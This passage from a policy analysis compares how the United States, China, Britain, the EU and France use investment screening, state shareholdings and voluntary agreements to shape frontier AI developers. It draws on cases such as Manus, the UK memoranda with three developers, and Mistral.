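China's national and local governments also invest in the industry. Company records show that a national AI fund started in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). In March 2025 the developer Zhipu raised more than a billion yuan from investors that included state funds from the city of Hangzhou. The best-known state shareholding is in ByteDance, which trains its own models. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed company had taken 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and that the government could appoint a director there.

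These sums are small by American standards. Anthropic raised eight times the national fund's capital from private and foreign investors in its May 2026 round alone. State money still matters more in China than its size suggests, because developers that must turn away American investors have fewer other sources of capital. If a city fund invests in a developer after Beijing has discouraged the developer's foreign backers, the fund can ask for more than its money would normally buy, such as a local office or work for local industry. Screening and state capital could reinforce each other in this way, though there is little public evidence of what the funds ask for.

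Manus's ownership may also fit the pattern that the Cairo Review calls state steering. If Tencent, a private company that depends on official goodwill, becomes the largest shareholder, Beijing will have kept Manus out of American ownership without buying a stake itself.

### Convergence or a different system

A&O Shearman's *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026) treats the Manus decision as a sign that the United States and China now each review the other's deals on security grounds. A stronger claim is that the United States is moving towards the Chinese system as a whole, in its use of state capital as well as screening.

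American and Chinese screening rules look increasingly alike. Both governments now consider more than where a company is registered, hold individuals as well as companies responsible, and have ordered buyers to undo completed deals. The United States has also controlled access to AI models and taken shares in strategic companies, and some of its politicians want public stakes in frontier developers. A Chinese official could reasonably say that Washington has come to accept Beijing's long-held view that advanced technology companies are too important to leave to private investors.

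China seems to have adopted American methods at least as much as the United States has adopted Chinese ones. The United States was screening outbound investment by 2025, before China's new outbound regulation, and it has used export controls against Chinese technology companies for years. Two rivals that each fear losing an advantage would probably adopt similar rules even if their political systems had little in common.

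The governments differ more in how they treat their own developers. No American agency is known to have told OpenAI or Anthropic to refuse money from a particular country, and Gulf funds bought stakes in both. The US government has not yet taken shares in a frontier developer, whereas Chinese public funds own parts of AI developers. The Treasury published a long proposal and asked for comments, under a law Congress had passed, while the NDRC published one line.

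The two countries do follow different procedures for investment, but the difference is easy to exaggerate. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was nearly as abrupt and unexplained as the Manus order. However, Anthropic could have sued, and a court might have ruled for it, as one did in its dispute with the Pentagon. When officials are in a hurry, the main difference between the two systems seems to be that American officials can lose in court, which is a substantial difference. American policy is getting closer to China's in how much investment it restricts, but there is much less evidence that the United States is adopting China's practice of directly telling developers whose money to take.

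Manus is weak evidence about how often China intervenes. It was unusually famous, it had visibly left China, and its buyer was one of the largest American technology companies, so officials had good reasons to make an example of it. The case shows that Beijing is willing to reverse a completed sale and able to make the parties comply, but not how many smaller deals officials allowed or how many founders gave up on a foreign buyer before seeking approval. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports a chilling effect on Chinese founders, which is plausible, but nobody has counted the deals they abandoned. The evidence from the American side is just as limited. The Treasury's inquiry ended without any announcement, which could mean that it found no violation, found one it couldn't prove, or lost interest once the company had moved.

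## Britain and the European Union compared

The American and Chinese governments can put heavy pressure on leading AI developers because the companies are under their jurisdiction. Britain and the European Union mostly can't, because American companies make most of the models they want to use and test. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it has belonged to Google since 2014.

If agreements with developers and investment screening both come from a general wish for control, governments that do more of one should also do more of the other. A government might instead rely on agreements because it has no power over a developer's owners. Comparing countries provides only a weak test of these ideas.

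### The British memoranda

In 2025 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed memoranda of understanding with three frontier developers and published the texts. The US Commerce Department has not published its testing agreements. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* came out in February, followed by the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* in July and the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* in December.

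| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | Tools to help people find government information and services online | Use across government, possibly in justice, defence and education | Engineering help, a possible "Gemini for Government", and a version of Gemini based on England's school curriculum |
| Data centres | Only a general aim of securing the AI supply chain and future infrastructure | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas the government has picked for data centres | Not mentioned; support for automated laboratories |
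| Security research | Continued work with the AI Security Institute on capabilities and risks | Possible new programme for sharing technical information with the institute | Joint research, and information on AI progress, economic effects and security risks |
| Access to models | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "Priority technical access" for the institute |
| Legal force | Not binding | Not binding | Not binding; runs for 36 months |

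The OpenAI memorandum is the loosest of the three. It introduces most of its specific ideas with "may include", so OpenAI could do none of them and still comply. The DeepMind memorandum makes firmer promises, including priority access for British scientists to tools such as AlphaGenome, but it isn't binding either. None of the three gives the government a role in deciding when a model is released.

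Google LLC, of Mountain View, California, signed the agreement with Britain for DeepMind. Many of DeepMind's researchers work in London, but Google LLC is an American company and has to obey American export controls.

The American testing agreements deal with national security. The British memoranda also cover public services, science and economic growth, probably because Britain has to offer something in return for cooperation. It can't threaten to stop OpenAI from exporting a model, but it can offer a large public sector as a customer, sites for data centres and a strong research community.

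All three texts say they don't affect future government purchases. Even so, DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. The assistant will start by helping people find work and training. Anthropic describes the project as building on its memorandum. A company that has spent months exploring public services with a department has an advantage when the department wants to buy something, though the choice of Anthropic doesn't show favouritism.

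### What the AI Security Institute receives

Britain set up the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models. Developers voluntarily give it early access to models and technical information. No British law appears to require a developer to submit a model for testing.

The DeepMind memorandum is the only one that mentions access to models, but the AI Security Institute had already been testing DeepMind's models for about two years. The institute also has a separate research memorandum with the company. The institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the research memorandum provides for shared data and ideas, joint publications, and initial work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out and on AI's effects on the economy.

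"Priority technical access" could mean several things. The memorandum doesn't specify how many days before a release the institute will get a model, or whether it will get a version without safeguards, as American testers often do.

Voluntary access proved fragile in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials check new models first. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic did not share its Mythos model with the institute. Britain's memorandum with Anthropic was unenforceable and did not promise access, so Britain turned to diplomacy. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, reportedly lobbied for the reversal that came in October.

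Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". British testing now seems to depend on the White House's tolerance as well as the developers' consent. According to Bloomberg, the institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. Its skill gives companies a reason to cooperate, but it didn't keep Anthropic's cooperation when Washington objected.

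The EU relies more on law. Since August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models on the European market, demand access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission therefore needs memoranda with developers less than Britain does, at least for models already on the market. Its powers are less useful before a release, and a developer that disliked the terms could keep a model out of Europe.

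### Screening British buyers as well as foreign ones

Britain reviews investment under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lists 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, defence and data infrastructure. A buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before its holding of shares or votes rises above 25% in a company that does specified work in one of these sectors. The same duty applies before the holding passes 50% or reaches 75%.

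White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) explains that British buyers have the same duty to notify as foreign ones. A deal completed without the required approval is legally void, and the buyer can face a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher. The government has never imposed such a penalty, although it found about 40 possible offences in the latest year.

Once officials accept a notification, they have 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a detailed review. The review takes up to 30 more working days, and officials can extend it by another 45. Ministers can then clear the deal, attach conditions or prohibit it. They can also call in deals that did not require notification, for up to five years after completion. This power covers smaller stakes that give the buyer material influence over the company's policy.

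The British government can set conditions on the sale of a stake in an AI developer even when the buyer and seller are both British. If a Singaporean fund and a British investor each wanted to buy 30% of a British AI developer, both would have to notify the government and wait for its decision. In the United States, CFIUS could review only the fund's purchase.

The government has used this power on British buyers. In 2022 it imposed conditions when Epiris, a London private equity firm, bought Sepura, which makes radios for the emergency services. RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* cites the case as an example of concern about losing assured access to an important capability.

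The Act applies only when ownership or influence changes. It gives ministers no power over founders who keep their shares or over the release of a dangerous model. It also doesn't cover the sale of DeepMind, because ministers can't call in deals completed before November 2020.

In principle, the Act covers some deals abroad, because it can apply to a foreign company that operates in Britain or supplies customers there. Ministers might therefore be able to review a purchase that gave someone material influence over OpenAI or Anthropic. But they would find it hard to enforce an order beyond the company's British business, and they would risk losing the access that these companies voluntarily give the government's institute.

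### How much scrutiny British buyers get

The British government received a record 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). It cleared 95.6% of the deals it reviewed without a detailed examination. It issued 60 call-in notices, six of them for deals that nobody had notified, and made nine final orders. Eight of the orders set conditions and one prohibited a deal.

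Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) links British buyers to five of the nine final orders, just over half of the call-ins (52%) and 72% of the notifications that officials accepted. The firm takes this as evidence that the system doesn't depend on nationality. The duty to notify doesn't, but officials treat buyers from different countries very differently once they have notified.

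Buyers linked to China made only about 2% of notifications but accounted for 30% of call-ins. For the 1,220 notifications reviewed, these percentages imply that officials called in about one in 28 deals with a British link and roughly three in four with a Chinese link. The Chinese figure is especially rough because the 2% is rounded and some called-in deals had not been notified. Rounding can't explain such a large gap, though Chinese investors may also have chosen more sensitive companies.

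The British share also overstates how often officials examine purely domestic deals. Baker McKenzie points out that a purchase can be linked to several countries, and that a link may reflect either the immediate buyer's headquarters or its ultimate owner. A Chinese-owned company in London could therefore count as both British and Chinese. This may have happened with the year's only prohibited deal, a planned British joint venture that would have given a Chinese company graphene technology belonging to Versarien, a British firm.

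The Act extends security review to domestic investment, but the published figures can't show how many of the deals involved no foreign interest.

### The figures and the definition for AI

According to Baker McKenzie, 7% of call-ins in the latest year involved the AI sector, down from 21% the year before and 15% two years before. Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) gives a total of 56 call-ins for the previous year, so the number of AI cases fell from about 12 to about four. None of the nine final orders was in the AI sector.

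Britain signed its memoranda with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in those same 12 months. This is a weak counterexample to the idea that agreements and screening rise together, because the fall of eight cases could mean that fewer sensitive AI companies were for sale.

Officials may also have become more interested in the buildings and equipment that AI needs. Data infrastructure appeared in 30% of call-ins, up from 11%, a rise from about six cases to 18. Three of the final orders involved that sector. The government was also encouraging OpenAI to help expand Britain's computing capacity, so it seems to want this investment but also to monitor closely who owns the result.

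The current definition of AI in the Act's regulations covers companies that research or develop AI for three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't clearly fit any of these. A developer whose models can find software flaws probably qualifies under cybersecurity, so the definition would cover most frontier developers if they did the work in Britain.

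In March 2026 the government announced it would change the definition. *It's that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) says the sector will focus on companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most companies that only use them. Irwin Mitchell's *National Security and Investment Regime (NSI) Reforms* adds that consumer AI and ordinary business use will fall outside the definition. A retailer that buys a standard system to track its stock would no longer have to worry about notifying, but a company that retrains an open-weight model might. The final wording will matter most for firms that make small adjustments to other companies' models.

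These changes require secondary legislation, which the government planned for later in 2026, and RUSI still described them as pending in late September. They would reduce the number of AI notifications without loosening control over frontier developers, so a further fall would not be evidence that ministers had lost interest in advanced AI. Mitchell and colleagues note that the government expects the whole package of sector changes to have little effect on the number of notifications.

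In July 2026 the British government announced that its investment screening unit would move from the Cabinet Office to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to Goodwin. The name suggests that this department also took over DSIT's science and technology work. If so, one department would both work with AI developers as partners and screen their prospective buyers. That could make the two policies more consistent, but could also make officials reluctant to upset a company they were trying to attract.

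### The EU's new screening rules

In the EU, national governments decide whether to allow a foreign investment. A 2019 regulation lets them share information and the Commission give opinions, but it doesn't require countries to screen investments. The regulation lists AI among the technologies that governments may consider when they do. A buyer blocked by one country could look for a similar company in another with weaker rules.

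The Commission proposed a stricter regulation in January 2024. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on 11 December 2025. The text requires every member state to have a screening system that covers at least a set list of sectors, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. National governments keep the final decision.

The new rules apply 18 months after they enter into force, so they can't apply before the second half of 2027. Until then the 2019 regulation remains in effect, and a country that doesn't screen AI investment today doesn't have to start.

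The new regulation also requires governments to screen investments by EU companies that non-EU investors control. For example, an American or Chinese group could not avoid review by buying a French AI company through a subsidiary in Luxembourg. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Hungary, which had stopped a Hungarian company with a parent in Bermuda from buying a gravel quarry. The court held that the 2019 regulation didn't cover the purchase, because the buyer was itself an EU company.

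This brings the EU closer to Britain in checking who ultimately owns or controls a corporate buyer. Unlike Britain's rules, however, the EU rules would still not cover domestic buyers, such as a German family buying a German AI company.

The EU's code of practice for AI came from the AI Act, while the Commission proposed the new investment screening rules as part of a wider policy on economic security. Both were agreed in the second half of 2025, but the Commission had proposed the screening reform almost two years earlier. The timing is therefore poor evidence that they were part of a common plan or that either caused the other.

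### France and Mistral

France has done more than Britain to support a domestic developer. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, trains general-purpose models and publishes the weights of many of them. The French state is one of its investors and customers, and has defended its interests in Brussels.

The investment came first, when Bpifrance, France's public investment bank, took part in Mistral's €105 million opening round in June 2023, weeks after the company was founded. It invested again in September 2025, in a €1.7 billion round that valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Neither party published the size of Bpifrance's stake or any special rights attached to it. Bpifrance invests in many French start-ups, so the stake alone is weak evidence that the government wanted to control an AI developer.

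In late 2025, France's armed forces ministry awarded Mistral a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use its models on French-controlled infrastructure. If Mistral objected to a military use, the French state would have more leverage than the Pentagon had over Anthropic, because Mistral is smaller and depends more on state support. But France would also have more to lose by punishing its main domestic supplier.

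The French government has also tried to protect Mistral from regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act and argued for codes of conduct instead. Mistral had campaigned against such rules with the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. The final Act still included binding rules.

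France can also protect Mistral from a takeover. A buyer from outside the EU and the European Economic Area needs the finance ministry's permission to hold more than 25% of the votes in an unlisted French company that does sensitive work, which includes research and development in AI. The government is willing to refuse even American buyers. In 2020 it turned down Teledyne's offer for Photonis, which makes components for night-vision equipment. French buyers need no permission unless a foreign investor controls them.

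France is not publicly known to have used this power in Mistral's case. The largest investor in Mistral's 2025 funding round was ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, which paid €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. An EU buyer needs permission only if it takes control, so ASML's purchase appears not to have required it.

France also welcomes foreign state money in other parts of the industry. In May 2025 Bpifrance and Mistral announced a 1.4-gigawatt data-centre campus near Paris with Nvidia and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that holds shares in three American developers. The French government evidently doesn't think independence from American AI requires independence from foreign capital. It may be more willing to accept foreign ownership of data centres than of the companies that train models in them.

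### Four countries side by side

Britain also supports domestic companies with public money, though on a smaller scale. The Datatech Times' *UK Sovereign AI Unit backs eleven companies with £500m mandate* (2026) reports on a government unit that supports British AI firms. "Backs" could mean shares, grants or computing time, so the headline doesn't show how much of any company the state owns.

| Country | Agreements with developers | Screening of foreign buyers | Screening of domestic buyers | State shareholding |
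|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing agreements with five developers; military contracts | Yes | No | None in a frontier developer |
| Britain | Memoranda with three developers; testing by consent | Yes | Yes, above 25% in listed sectors | None known in a frontier developer |
| France | Military framework agreement with Mistral | Yes | No | Bpifrance holds part of Mistral |
| China | No comparable voluntary agreements known; compulsory model registration | Yes | No general review known, but officials steer investment informally | Public funds own parts of some developers |

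All four countries screen foreign buyers, so the table can't show whether agreements depend on that screening. Only Britain formally screens domestic buyers, but many other things about Britain could explain why it has signed so many memoranda, such as its early investment in testing or its lack of a large British-owned developer.

Even if two policies matched in all four countries, that would be weak evidence of a connection. If two unrelated policies each had an even chance of being adopted in any country, they would still match in all four one time in 16. The countries are not independent cases either, since a change of mind in the American government interrupted British testing, and the American and Chinese governments watch each other's rules closely.

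Britain reviews domestic buyers but owns no known share of a frontier developer, while France owns part of one but does not review domestic buyers, so neither policy requires the other. The comparison cannot show whether agreements and screening tend to increase together. That would take dated records from many more governments, with AI counted separately. Britain publishes a separate count for AI, but CFIUS does not.
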